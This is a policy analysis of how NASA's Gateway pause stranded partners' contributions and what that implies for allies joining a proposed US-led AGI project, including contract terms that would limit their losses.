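The result depends heavily on how a government values jobs and skills, and governments have an incentive to value them generously. Wages are part of the cost of the hardware, so they do not count as a benefit just because the workers live in the country. If the same engineers would otherwise have built weather satellites, the benefit is only what they gained from Gateway beyond what the satellite work would have given them. Skills can count as a benefit or as part of the salvage value, but not both.

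Canada's figures are too uncertain to calculate its loss properly. But it had lost nothing by March 2026 if Jeremy Hansen's flight a week later, the skills its companies gained and the reusable designs are together worth at least about C$600 million.

The formula also omits the value of a flight that a partner was promised but had not yet paid for. If the UAE had spent almost nothing on its airlock, its calculated loss would be close to zero, even though it no longer has a route to lunar orbit.

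### Why specialised hardware weakens its builder

A low salvage value increases the loss and also makes it harder to negotiate a replacement. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains why with the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it to print for one publisher, which pays $5,500 a day, just enough for the owner to break even. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by switching. The publisher can therefore take almost $2,000 a day from the owner. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) later described this as the "hold-up" potential that specialised investments create.

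The invented country is in the same position. Before it built anything, it could have turned down any offer worth less than $1 billion. After the cancellation, it gains by accepting anything worth more than $150 million, because the hardware is worth only that much elsewhere. The lead country can therefore offer far less than it originally promised and still reach a deal.

NASA's pause of Gateway left its partners negotiating from a weaker position, though there is no sign that NASA did it to get better terms from them, and it had other reasons. In June 2026, ESA's Josef Aschbacher said of flights for European astronauts, "We have to really start again", Aviation Week reported.

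Hold-up weakens a partner more when it has already spent heavily, because unspent money gives it more bargaining power than a finished module that fits only one station. ESA has not started full-scale manufacturing of I-Hab, its living module, so it can still spend the manufacturing money on something NASA wants more.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) considers how two parties can protect an exchange that requires irreversible, specialised investments. Each can give the other a "hostage", something it would lose by breaking the relationship. This discourages both from leaving and may compensate whoever is left behind.

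Gateway's partners carried more risk than NASA did. A partner that left had to hand over any hardware the programme needed, but NASA had no such obligation. NASA had spent billions on the station, but it could reuse some of its hardware without the partners. It plans to send the station's power and propulsion element to Mars. *NASA's canceled lunar space station tech will help build the Artemis moon base* (Dinner, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman is adapting electrical and mechanical parts from HALO, the first living quarters, for three demonstration missions on the lunar surface. Neither NASA nor the company has given dates for these missions.

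Around 1990, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that no contract can cover every possible event, and that the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the cases left out. Ownership therefore gives a party bargaining power, but only if the others want the asset or the owner can use it alone. ESA owns I-Hab and can refuse to hand it over, but refusing matters little now that NASA is no longer building a station around it.

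### Four possible explanations

Four things might explain why some partners did better than others: the legal form of the agreement, NASA's need for the part, the timing of delivery, and other uses for the hardware.

The legal form of an agreement did not determine what a partner kept. Canada had the most formal agreement, a published treaty that specified two flights. Japan's Gateway flight and its two landings under the rover agreement rested on arrangements with no force of their own in international law. Both countries' Gateway flights lost their destination, but both of Japan's landings survived. The terms of the agreements did matter, because Canada's treaty named Artemis II as the mission for one seat, and Japan's rover agreement was separate from Gateway. Nobody has brought a formal dispute against NASA, so a treaty might still prove more useful in one.

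NASA's need for a partner's hardware did more to keep that hardware in use than to secure the seats promised in return. NASA has kept using European service modules because Orion cannot fly without them, but the seats that two of those modules were meant to help earn still have no destination. Japan's rover is also important to NASA's plans, but Japan kept its landings because the rover was to earn flights to the Moon's surface, where NASA still wants to go.

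NASA's need for Europe's service modules may have helped Europe get Luca Parmitano's seat on Artemis III. No other Gateway partner has received a new Artemis seat since the pause. But Aschbacher said NASA had specifically wanted a test pilot, and Parmitano is one, so it is hard to know how much the modules mattered.

Canada kept Hansen's seat because NASA wanted to fly Artemis II with or without a station. Hansen flew years before Canada could deliver its arm, but that timing doesn't explain why Canada kept the seat. When NASA announced the pause on 24 March, no partner's astronaut had flown on an Artemis mission, and Hansen's seat was still a promise. Timing better explains the outcome for Europe's early service modules, which settled what Europe owed for the International Space Station before any cancellation.

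The potential to reuse hardware has not yet visibly affected how much each partner lost. By early December 2026, no partner had announced a confirmed new mission for its Gateway hardware. Novaspace expected the Emirati airlock to be harder to reuse than other contributions because it was designed so specifically for a station in lunar orbit. Canada's arm and Europe's radio system look more adaptable. If they are used in new missions and the airlock is not, reusability will become a more convincing explanation for the uneven losses.

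The evidence is therefore enough to reject the simple claims that a formal treaty protects a partner's seats and that supplying an essential part does. It cannot show how much each factor matters. Japan's rover fits the new plan, has its own agreement and was still in basic design when NASA changed course. Any of these could have protected Japan, and no other partner had exactly two of them. The table has only seven rows, two partners account for two rows each, and all seven concern one decision by one government.

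A different US decision would have hurt different partners. The White House's 2025 proposal to retire Orion would have left three of Europe's service modules unused, while Canada would have kept its seat on Artemis II. Even the partners that did well in 2026 could still lose out, since Japan's two landings are still only promises.

### The case that the partners lost little

The losses look much smaller if Gateway is seen mainly as industrial policy. The partners spent most of their money at home, and their companies still have the engineers and the experience. The partners also avoid the cost of operating hardware on a station that was running years late. The flights they lost were to lunar orbit, so a partner that gets a landing instead could end up with something better than it was promised.

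NASA also has reasons to treat its partners well. The Atlantic Council argued in April 2026 that NASA had not yet settled the contracts for its Moon base, which left room for allied habitats and robots. The White House wanted to cut $3.4 billion from NASA's science programmes in 2027 and cancel forty missions, so partners' money could become more valuable. China is also recruiting partners. Charity Weeden, a former NASA associate administrator, told the Atlantic Council that the United States should lead "with its allies, not standing alone".

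This argument is right about industry and is a good reason to distrust any estimate that treats all the money as lost. It is weaker on the partners' place in the queue for flights. The only foreign countries with announced landings are Japan, which had a separate deal for them, and Italy, which offered new hardware. ESA is still negotiating, and in June Aschbacher hoped for "some more clarity" by the end of the year.

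NASA's need for partners also doesn't protect any particular partner. If Europe asks too much for a piece of surface equipment, NASA may be able to get it from another country or an American company, and this becomes easier as more partners want a place at the base. So the base could be good for international cooperation overall and still leave Canada or the UAE worse off than it expected.

The partners may still recover most of what they lost. The pause will have worked out well for Europe's astronauts if Europe gets three landings without a large new contribution. If Europe has to pay again for each landing, any estimate of its losses should include the cost of those new contributions.

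### A lunar programme without NASA

Some commentators think the partners should build something together instead of trying to renegotiate. The Space Review's *After Gateway* (2026), an essay written soon after the pause, proposes a base at the lunar south pole run by the space agencies of Europe, Japan, India, Canada, South Korea and Australia. Their governments would sign a binding agreement and create an organisation with its own legal personality. Each member would have one vote, however much it paid, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

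The members would put a value on their stranded Gateway hardware and count it towards what they owed the new organisation. They would put infrastructure into lunar orbit between 2027 and 2032, establish a permanent robotic base by 2038, and then send astronauts. The essay estimates that the programme would cost $20 billion to $30 billion up to the first crewed operations. It argues that the plan would not conflict with the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding American-led principles for space exploration, because the accords do not commit signatories to any particular programme.

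The proposal addresses two of the partners' problems at Gateway, because no single government could change the plan alone and a contributor's past work would have an agreed value. It also builds on existing relationships. Japan and India are working on a joint lunar mission that will carry European instruments. ESA began studying a European-led space station in February 2026, with Japan and Canada as proposed partners. In June, it extended its cooperation agreement with India to 2032 and widened it to include human and robotic exploration (ESA, 2026).

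The essay's financial argument is much less convincing. The essay says that ESA "is not being asked to spend more money", but crediting old hardware does not pay for new rockets and landers. Even if the members valued their Gateway hardware at $4 billion, the top of the essay's estimate, they would still have to find at least $16 billion. The hardware estimate also looks high. Europe and Canada together seem to have spent well under $2 billion on Gateway hardware, so Japan would have had to spend more than $1 billion to bring the total to even $3 billion. The estimate may include money that the partners had committed but not yet spent.

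The consortium's budget of $20 billion to $30 billion looks low for what its members would have to build. ESA estimates that a European crew ship that could reach only low Earth orbit would cost about €9 billion. That is between a third and a half of the budget, and the members would still need vehicles to take astronauts to the Moon and land them there. NASA plans to spend about $30 billion on its own base over a decade, and it already has a rocket and a crew ship that have flown people around the Moon. The essay relies partly on India's low costs, citing a robotic landing for about $75 million, but that is a poor guide to the cost of a mission that has to keep people alive.

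Reusing the hardware would be difficult too. I-Hab would need so many changes to become the core of a surface habitat that building a new module might be cheaper, despite the essay's claim that it could be converted "with minimal redesign". The Gateway memoranda's rules on withdrawal and American technology would also still apply to Canada and Japan.

Equal votes in the consortium would not remove the danger of cancellation. Under the essay's proposal, Europe would provide the Ariane 6 rocket, a cargo lander, a habitat and a communications network. If Europe's governments cut their funding, Canada could again own a robotic arm with nowhere to use it. One president or agency head would be less likely to make such a decision alone, but the consortium would depend on budgets from many more parliaments.

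The countries with the best American offers would have the least reason to join. Japan would not want to risk losing two landings within the next decade or so for a programme that would send its first crew in 2038 at the earliest. Italy also has its own deal. Without Japan's life-support equipment and Italy's manufacturing, the project would be harder and more expensive for the remaining members.

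The partners have not chosen this route so far. The essay called on the ESA Council to approve, in June 2026, a feasibility study of alternatives to Gateway, including a base run by several agencies. ESA's published outcomes from that meeting do not mention such a study. In October, the Council instead discussed a plan that combines more European autonomy with international cooperation. *A Roma l’ESA proporrà ai ministri un sistema europeo* (Maglione, 2026) reports that ministers meeting in Rome will consider a European system for human spaceflight. The consortium would need such a system, but Europe could build one without joining a consortium.

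A full lunar programme without NASA is therefore not a realistic replacement for the lost flights in the next ten years, but smaller joint projects could still help. In the printing-press example, the second publisher's willingness to pay $3,500 protects the owner even if that publisher never prints a page. Similarly, if a European-led station could use Canada's arm and Japan's life-support equipment, both countries would have a better alternative to whatever NASA offers, and NASA would have to offer them more.

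## How an ally's stake in a US-led AGI project could be stranded

No ally has a stake in a US-led AGI project, because nobody had set one up by December 2026. Private American companies build the most advanced AI, and allied governments and businesses buy access to it. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, reports that the Trump administration plans to name more than two dozen companies AI "national champions" to support their sales abroad. In June, Trump was also open to partial public ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

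A shared project therefore exists only in proposals, but some are detailed enough to show what an ally would contribute, what it would receive and how it could lose out.

### The main proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" in which the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would pool money and resources to build very large computing clusters and train AI models on them. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's financial contribution affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. The US government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

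Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, prefers a model in which the partners own shares. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid for what they used, and they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes but needed some allied votes for important decisions. The founding agreements were provisional but required the permanent ones to safeguard members' investments. The Japanese and Canadian Gateway memoranda contain no such requirement.

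Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AGI and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, an average of just under 2 per cent each. The draft reserves 10 per cent for all countries that stay within its limits on AI training, and other countries and companies could buy the rest. The draft is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

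Under a separate Forethought plan, "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would trade chips, data centres and investment for guaranteed access to American AI. This plan does not include the joint project.

| Proposal | Allies give | Allies get | Protection if the United States changes course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | Money, chips, researchers, energy | Use of the trained models, either remotely or through licensed copies | They can withdraw |
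| Forethought's AGI treaty | Money or help in kind, and a promise not to train the largest models without approval | Profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips | Half the computing is outside the United States, with kill switches and divided control of the models |
| Forethought's middle-power plan | Chips, data centres, investment, diplomatic support | The same commercial access as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces | A threat to supply China instead, or to destroy US data centres |

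An earlier, more ambitious proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would have given one international body the sole right to develop advanced AI and distributed the benefits among its members.

The two Forethought plans are mainly meant to stop the United States from keeping AGI to itself. Under the draft treaty, the leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. The models would be encrypted, with the parts spread among the founders, and would run only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures could make an American takeover much harder, but they would not protect an ally if Washington lost interest in the project, as it did with Gateway.

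The voting rules have the same gap. The draft requires a two-thirds majority for "major decisions", such as deploying a model or handing the technology to a private company, so the United States could not make them alone. Cancelling the project or cutting its budget is not on the list and needs only a simple majority, so the United States could apparently do either with its own votes. The draft also has no clause on withdrawal, termination or refunds.

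Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most of its allies reasonably content, because they could otherwise leave and take their resources elsewhere. The freedom to leave gives an ally good protection before it has paid for anything. But Gateway's partners also had that freedom, and it was little use to them once they had built hardware for one particular station.

Of the three plans, only the middle-power plan directly addresses what happens if the United States "suddenly changes its mind once it has superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. It proposes that allies should be able to destroy American data centres in response. Washington might not believe that a country it helps defend would do this. Even if the threat worked, it would only deter the United States from cutting off access, and would not get an ally's money back after a cancellation.

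### What an ally would have left

An ally's loss would depend heavily on what it had contributed, because some contributions stay under its control and others do not.

A joint project would spend most of an ally's money on chips and buildings. If the partnership then broke down, the ally would have only its share of the project. Few buyers would want a 2 per cent stake in a project that its majority owner had abandoned, and Forethought's draft does not provide for selling one. Shares in a listed AI company would be easier to sell. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so a 1 per cent stake would have cost $9.65 billion. But ordinary shares give their owner no right to use the company's models. If Washington restricted foreign sales, an ally would want to sell its shares, but their price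 would probably fall.

A data centre on allied soil would stay there if the United States cancelled the project, and it would have many more uses than a module for a lunar station. Its owner could rent the computers to universities, businesses or another AI developer. Computing equipment accounts for most of the cost of a data centre and sells at similar prices worldwide, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so an ally could expect to find buyers abroad. But chips age quickly. Suppose an ally spends $10 billion, including $7 billion on chips. If the chips lose a third of their value each year, they will be worth about $4.7 billion after one year and $3.1 billion after two. That rate is illustrative, but any such decline would make a long "pause" like Gateway's expensive for the ally.

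The ally would also need models to run in the data centre. If it lost access to the American ones, it could use models that anyone can download or train its own, but either might be less capable. If an American company owned the data centre, the ally might be left with little more than tax revenue from the building and subsidies it would have to write off.

Chip-making is the allied contribution that would best keep its value. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. Forethought's Intelsat study calls both companies' parts of the supply chain "currently irreplaceable". These allies would mainly be offering future supply, which they would still control after a break with the United States and could sell to other customers. They could not recover machines they had already delivered or sales they had turned down to serve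 the project first. Their bargaining power could also run out. The same study notes that the United States would depend on them less if it developed its own industry or already owned enough chips to build AGI.

Belfield suggests that Canada, France and Scandinavia could contribute cheap and plentiful electricity. A power station built for an AI project can supply homes and factories if the project ends, unless it is too far from them. But an ally that can connect a site quickly has more to offer than one whose main advantage is cheap power. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, even doubling electricity prices would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay would.

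If the partnership ends, an ally's researchers can go home, but they may not want to, and the project would keep the work they had already done. Security rules could also stop them from using what they had learned. Belfield expects a secure project to vet its staff and restrict their travel, and notes that some government facilities admit only citizens. Britain and Canada faced a similar problem after they handed over research and sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

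An ally can also lose its researchers without a joint project. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind for over $500 million a "cautionary tale". At the time, the deal looked like a sign of confidence in British AI.

Data is harder to take back than anything else on the list. If Britain let the project train a model on British health records, it would still have the records and could offer them to another developer. It could demand that the project delete its copy, but the model would already have learned from the data, and reliably removing what it learned could mean retraining it. The records would also be worth less, because a developer with access to the existing model would have less reason to pay for them.

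Forethought's draft would also bar members from training models above a set size without the project's approval. If the project collapsed after five years, a member could start its own programme, but selling chips or shares would not make up for the five years it had gone without building one.

### How the stake could be lost

An ally's stake could be stranded most simply if Congress did not provide the money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the United States paid for 52 per cent of that, its share would be $520 billion, about 21 times what Congress gave NASA for 2026. Companies might cover much of it, and the government could spread its payments over several years. But if Congress stopped paying halfway, the other founders could hardly cover the rest, since their own share would be only $150 billion.

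A new president could also drop the project, as could the president who started it. American policy towards Anthropic changed direction several times in 2026. Early in the year, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In June, the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. By November, the administration was planning to name the company a national champion. An ally whose contribution took five years to build would have to plan for such changes and for at least one presidential election.

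A third possibility is a redesign. Belfield assumes that AI will keep improving mainly through more computing power, and acknowledges that the case for a joint project would be much weaker if that stopped being true. If researchers found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the chips, the project might no longer need the extra data centres its allies were building. If it kept its American sites and dropped the foreign ones, those allies would be in much the same position as Europe with I-Hab, because the project would continue without their part.

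The project could also be privatized, as Intelsat was in 2001 after competition from cables and regional satellites had grown and the end of the Cold War had reduced American interest in it. Whether this strands an ally depends on what it was promised. An ally that owns shares may do well if it receives a fair price for them, but one that was promised access to future models will need the new owner to accept that promise. Forethought's draft protects members better against privatization than against cancellation, because the United States could not transfer the technology without allied votes.

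The fifth route is a security order. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut the models down for everyone. The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, and argued that the flaws this method could reveal were minor and that other public models could also find them.

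The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Some American users got access back before foreign users did. Bove reports that in the previous week the government had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again.

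Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's account of the order mentions no exception for allies or for anyone who had contributed, so the order still applied to British citizens. The comparison with a government project is limited, because these users were customers of a private company, had no treaty protecting them, and lost access for less than three weeks. An ally that had paid for a share of a government project might get an exemption, but it would be wise to ask for one in advance, since an order like this can take effect within hours.

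Finally, governments could ban or pause the work that the project exists to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using current, safe AI, so an ally might retain access to models the project had already finished. Its unused computing would be harder to salvage, because the coalition would track AI chips and check how they were used.

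People who want an AGI project to go ahead are also preparing for a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project develop ways to verify international limits on AI and plan what to do if it discovers unacceptable risks. Under Forethought's middle-power plan, allies would demand a pause if the United States appeared to be heading for global dominance. An ally could therefore lose the use of its contribution because Washington agreed to a halt the ally had asked for. The ally's government might reasonably think the halt was worth the money, but it would still have to justify the spending to its parliament.

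### Where Gateway is a poor guide

NASA stopped building Gateway because the station was no longer important enough to its plans. With AGI, the greater danger may be that the United States finds the project too valuable to share. Belfield accepts that the US government "may simply not want to share" access or benefits with any other country. An ally might be most at risk just after the project succeeded, when the United States had what it wanted and needed its allies less. By then the ally would have made nearly all of its contribution, which would make hold-up worse.

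The United States also has reasons to keep sharing. American AI companies want foreign customers, and the administration is trying to help them. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should import advanced American AI, and has co-written a report on how Washington could promote such exports. If this approach continues, an ally might get most of what it needs as a customer, without putting money into a joint project. The June order shows how quickly a customer can lose access, though the government soon reversed it.

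AI also develops much faster than a space station, so a lot can change during the year's notice that the Gateway agreements require. Forethought considers a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At anything close to that speed, an ally could receive proper notice and still see its contribution become obsolete before the notice period ended.

Public budgets would struggle to keep up with companies. Belfield points out that companies would already have ordered the leading chips while governments were still planning their first joint cluster, so the project would have to commit to buying the next generation. Even Intelsat, which Forethought presents as an example of speed, took two years from an American law to a signed agreement. An ally that waited for a firm treaty before spending might therefore be too late to contribute anything useful. If it spent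 early, it would take much the same risk as Canada, which paid MDA for two years before its Gateway treaty came into force.

An ally could lose less money than the Gateway partners because chips, power stations and shares all have other buyers, whereas the partners' Gateway hardware has no confirmed new mission yet. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers need "portability" in the AI they depend on, along with capacity, choice and bargaining power. Allies would benefit in the same way from making contributions they can move to another project.

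The wider loss could be much greater. When Germany and France lost their flights to Gateway, nobody in either country became less safe. Advanced AI can find weaknesses in software, so an ally that lost access might be less able to defend its hospitals and power grids. Its companies could also fall behind American competitors that still had access. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) notes that the most capable models are often unreleased. An ally might therefore not know how far behind it was. The formula for a partner's loss at Gateway would leave out most of these losses.

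Allies would also start with more bargaining power than most of Gateway's partners had. NASA could reach the Moon without the station, but the United States cannot currently build the most advanced AI chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Europe's service module is a closer comparison than its Gateway modules because Orion depends on it, but that did not stop the White House from proposing to retire Orion. Using this power would also be risky. Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could hold out if the United States threatened to stop defending them against China.

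### Where Gateway is a good guide

An AGI project that used public money would depend on yearly appropriations from Congress, as Gateway did. Congress could not easily commit future Congresses to fund a ten-year project. Even a law that set money aside would not force the administration to finish the work, as the Gateway pause showed.

The United States would probably also insist on the freedom to leave. It kept that freedom at Gateway, where the stakes were far lower, and Belfield and Forethought both propose giving it control of most decisions because they doubt it would join otherwise. A 52 per cent share of the votes would work much like NASA's control of the Gateway boards, in that allies could influence how the project ran but could not keep it going.

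Gateway's partners also needed American rockets to get most of their hardware to the station, and under Belfield's plan allies would need permission to use computers on American soil. Forethought's draft reduces this dependence by putting half the computing in other founding countries. An ally with a working data centre at home could at least keep running the equipment after a break with the United States, though it might not have the right to run the project's models on it.

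Once the original bargain was gone, an ally would depend on American goodwill for a new one, as Europe and Canada now do for their flights. How the June order ended is not encouraging, because in Bove's account Anthropic and the administration settled the terms without any allied government. Canada, which is both a Gateway partner and one of Forethought's proposed founders, is already trying to depend less on American technology companies. It is building up its own AI capacity and working with other countries issue by issue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

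## Contract terms that would reduce an ally's exposure

An ally joining a US-led AGI project could negotiate terms that limit its losses if the United States cancelled. This section describes eight such terms. The US government would have a reason to refuse each one, and US law restricts what it could promise even if it agreed.

### Benefits in stages

Canada flew an astronaut years before it could deliver its robotic arm, but Europe was still waiting for all three of its seats when NASA paused Gateway. An ally in an AGI project could similarly ask for early benefits, such as access to each new model when it is released or a set amount of computing time every year.

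Suppose an ally pays $1 billion at the start of each year for eight years. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the United States cancels after the ally has paid but before the ally receives anything for that year. The project then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one year, 81 per cent of surviving two, and 43 per cent of surviving all eight.

The ally is certain to make the first payment, has a 90 per cent chance of making the second, and so on:

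Expected payments = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷ = 5.7

If the project delivers a single benefit worth 10 at the end of year eight:

Expected benefit = 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.3

The ally can expect to lose 1.4. Now suppose the project delivers 1.25 at the end of every year, which also adds up to 10:

Expected benefit = 1.25 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁸) = 6.4

Both bargains cost 8 and deliver 10 if nobody cancels, but the ally now gains 0.7. The staged bargain is worth signing as long as the yearly risk of cancellation is below 20 per cent, whereas the other stops being worthwhile at just under 5 per cent.

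These sums leave out salvage value, which would improve both bargains, and the loss from waiting, which would make the single late benefit look even worse. They also leave out the possibility that an ally that saw trouble coming could stop paying. They assume that the risk is the same every year, when it might jump after an election or once the project succeeds. The most doubtful assumption is that the benefit divides into eight equal parts. If nearly all the value of an AGI project comes with its last model, early access to weaker ones will not be worth 1.25 a year.

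The United States might object that an ally could leave more easily after receiving several years of benefits. The project might also have nothing of its own to share at first. The United States could offer access to existing American models in the meantime, but it would have to buy that access from the private companies that own them.

### Payment on delivery

An ally would be safer still if it paid only when it received something. In the example, it would pay 8 on the day it received the benefit of 10, and nothing if the project ended early.

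| Terms | Expected payments | Expected benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benefit at the end | 5.7 | 4.3 | −1.4 |
| Eight yearly benefits | 5.7 | 6.4 | +0.7 |
| One benefit at the end, with payment on delivery | 3.4 | 4.3 | +0.9 |

Europe supplied its early service modules under roughly this kind of term, which protected NASA. The term gives much less protection to a partner that contributes hardware, such as Japan with its lunar rover, because the partner has to spend the money before it has anything to deliver.

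For an AGI project, the ally could promise a sum and release it once independent tests showed that a model met an agreed standard. Washington would probably refuse because it would want the money early, to buy the chips needed for training. Belfield lists cost-sharing first among the advantages of including allies, since it would spread the project's debt across several governments. The two sides might settle on instalments tied to visible progress, such as a data centre starting work.

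### Assets an ally can use alone

ESA owns I-Hab, its living module for Gateway, but ownership has given it little protection because the module was designed only for that station. An ally in an AGI project would therefore want to own something that also works without the project. It could build a data centre at home, through a company governed by its own law, with computers that can run any developer's models.

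The ally would also need American export licences that lasted as long as the chips they covered. Noetra, a Japanese initiative developing AI models for robots and industry, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings points out that the chips will leave Noetra exposed to US jurisdiction, and expects that Washington could use licence conditions on advanced chips to pressure allies that worked together.

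An ally should also avoid copying the Gateway rule on returning American goods when the work ends. If the United States supplied the chips for an allied data centre on those terms, the ally could lose the chips and be left with only the building.

Washington would object mainly on security grounds. It cannot guard a foreign site as closely as one at home, and by granting licences in advance it would give up the power to restrict the chips if the ally elected a hostile government.

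### Rights that survive termination

Article 24.5 of the Japanese Gateway memorandum lists the parts that stay in force after either side ends the agreement. These include the liability waivers, the rules on inventions and the restrictions on using each other's data, but not flights for astronauts.

An AGI agreement could add the ally's benefits to that list. It could give the ally a copy of every model the project completed while the ally was a member, with the documentation and software needed to run it. Alternatively, it could guarantee the ally a fixed amount of computing time for, say, five years after termination. The copy is the stronger right because the ally could run it in its own data centre, whereas computing time on American soil would depend on continued American consent. Both would lose value as newer models appeared.

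The United States could not recall a copy, which gives it a serious reason to refuse. For example, its June 2026 order suspending foreign access to Anthropic's newest models could not have shut down copies already running in allied data centres. Encrypting the copies and dividing the keys among the members would reduce the risk of theft, but an ally that needed an American key to run the model would again depend on American consent.

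### A fixed termination payment

When Gateway stopped, the partners had no agreed sum to ask for. An AGI agreement could set one in advance. In the example, the bargain with a single late benefit would break even with a refund from the United States of about 62 per cent of whatever the ally has paid by the time of cancellation. A full refund gives the same result as payment on delivery.

The US government already makes promises of this kind to companies. *Subpart 17.1* of its procurement rules lets an agency buy up to five years of supplies or services under one contract. If Congress does not fund a later year, the agency must cancel, and the contract can entitle the company to a payment up to a preset ceiling. The ceiling mainly covers start-up costs, such as special tools and training, and falls as the company recovers them through its sales. In one example in the rules, the ceiling is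 7 per cent of the total price for the second year and 1 per cent for the fifth.

The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) says that a cancellation penalty discourages the government from cancelling a contract and helps compensate the company if the government cancels anyway. The main argument against multiyear contracts, according to the same report, is that they make it harder for Congress and the Pentagon to cut spending when their priorities change.

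An ally would need a cancellation payment that rises over time, because an ally waiting for one late benefit has more to lose with every payment it makes. A company's exposure falls each year as the government pays it for finished goods. U.S. procurement rules require agencies to set aside money for possible cancellation costs. On the same principle, a full refund could require Washington to set aside as much as $8 billion by the final year, though delivering the benefits in stages would reduce that sum. These rules cover purchases, so a partnership would probably need its own law.

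### Money held by a third party

An ally could also pay into an account at a bank in a neutral country. The bank would release the money as the project reached agreed milestones and return the rest if it stopped. The United States could deposit the termination payment in the same account at the start, so that the ally would not have to sue for it.

Gateway is not a direct test of a third-party account, because the partners contributed hardware rather than money. The closest comparison is the money that Congress reserved for the station in 2025, which the partners had no claim to. An agreement on a third-party account would therefore have to specify who gets the money if the project stops and who decides that it has stopped. The account would protect only money that the bank had not yet released.

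The US government could reasonably object that the money would sit idle while competitors bought chips. An outside body would also need secret information to judge whether the project had reached its milestones, and Congress would have to fund the American deposit years before anyone might need it.

### Equal exit terms

The Gateway memoranda require a departing partner, but not NASA, to hand over hardware. If an AGI project applied the same exit terms to every member, any member that left would have to give the same notice and supply the others with the models, code and documents they needed to continue.

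Allies could make better use of this than Gateway's partners could, because an ally with its own large data centres might be able to keep using a model the project had already trained.

An AGI agreement could treat a long stoppage as an exit, so that a pause like Gateway's wouldn't bypass these terms. For example, if the United States spent less than half of its planned contribution for six months, the other members could act as though it had given notice.

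The United States would be very reluctant to leave its most sensitive technology with former partners. It might accept a narrower version in which no partner that leaves has to hand over anything. Even that would be better for an ally than the Gateway terms.

### Bargaining together

Italy's separate deal with NASA divided ESA's members. To avoid a similar split, allies negotiating over AGI could promise one another not to sign separately. They could also ask for a clause guaranteeing that if the United States later gives one ally better terms, the others get them too.

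Such a group would be hard to keep together. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, imagines allies building advanced AI without the United States and expects Washington to try to buy off individual members. It might offer Britain data-centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and computing in a form they cannot take back. This would discourage them from leaving, but it would also increase what each could lose if the project failed. Allies that only want to negotiate together could make a much smaller commitment, lasting until they sign.

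Washington seems to prefer separate deals in space, and it may in AI too. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that would bar countries from combining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. But the wording is broad enough to cover a group of allies.

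### What American law allows

No Congress can prevent a later one from changing the law. The Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes with Existing Contracts* quotes the Supreme Court: "Contracts, however express, cannot fetter the constitutional authority of Congress." But the United States may still owe damages for breaking a contract, so Congress can make it expensive for a later one to change the law.

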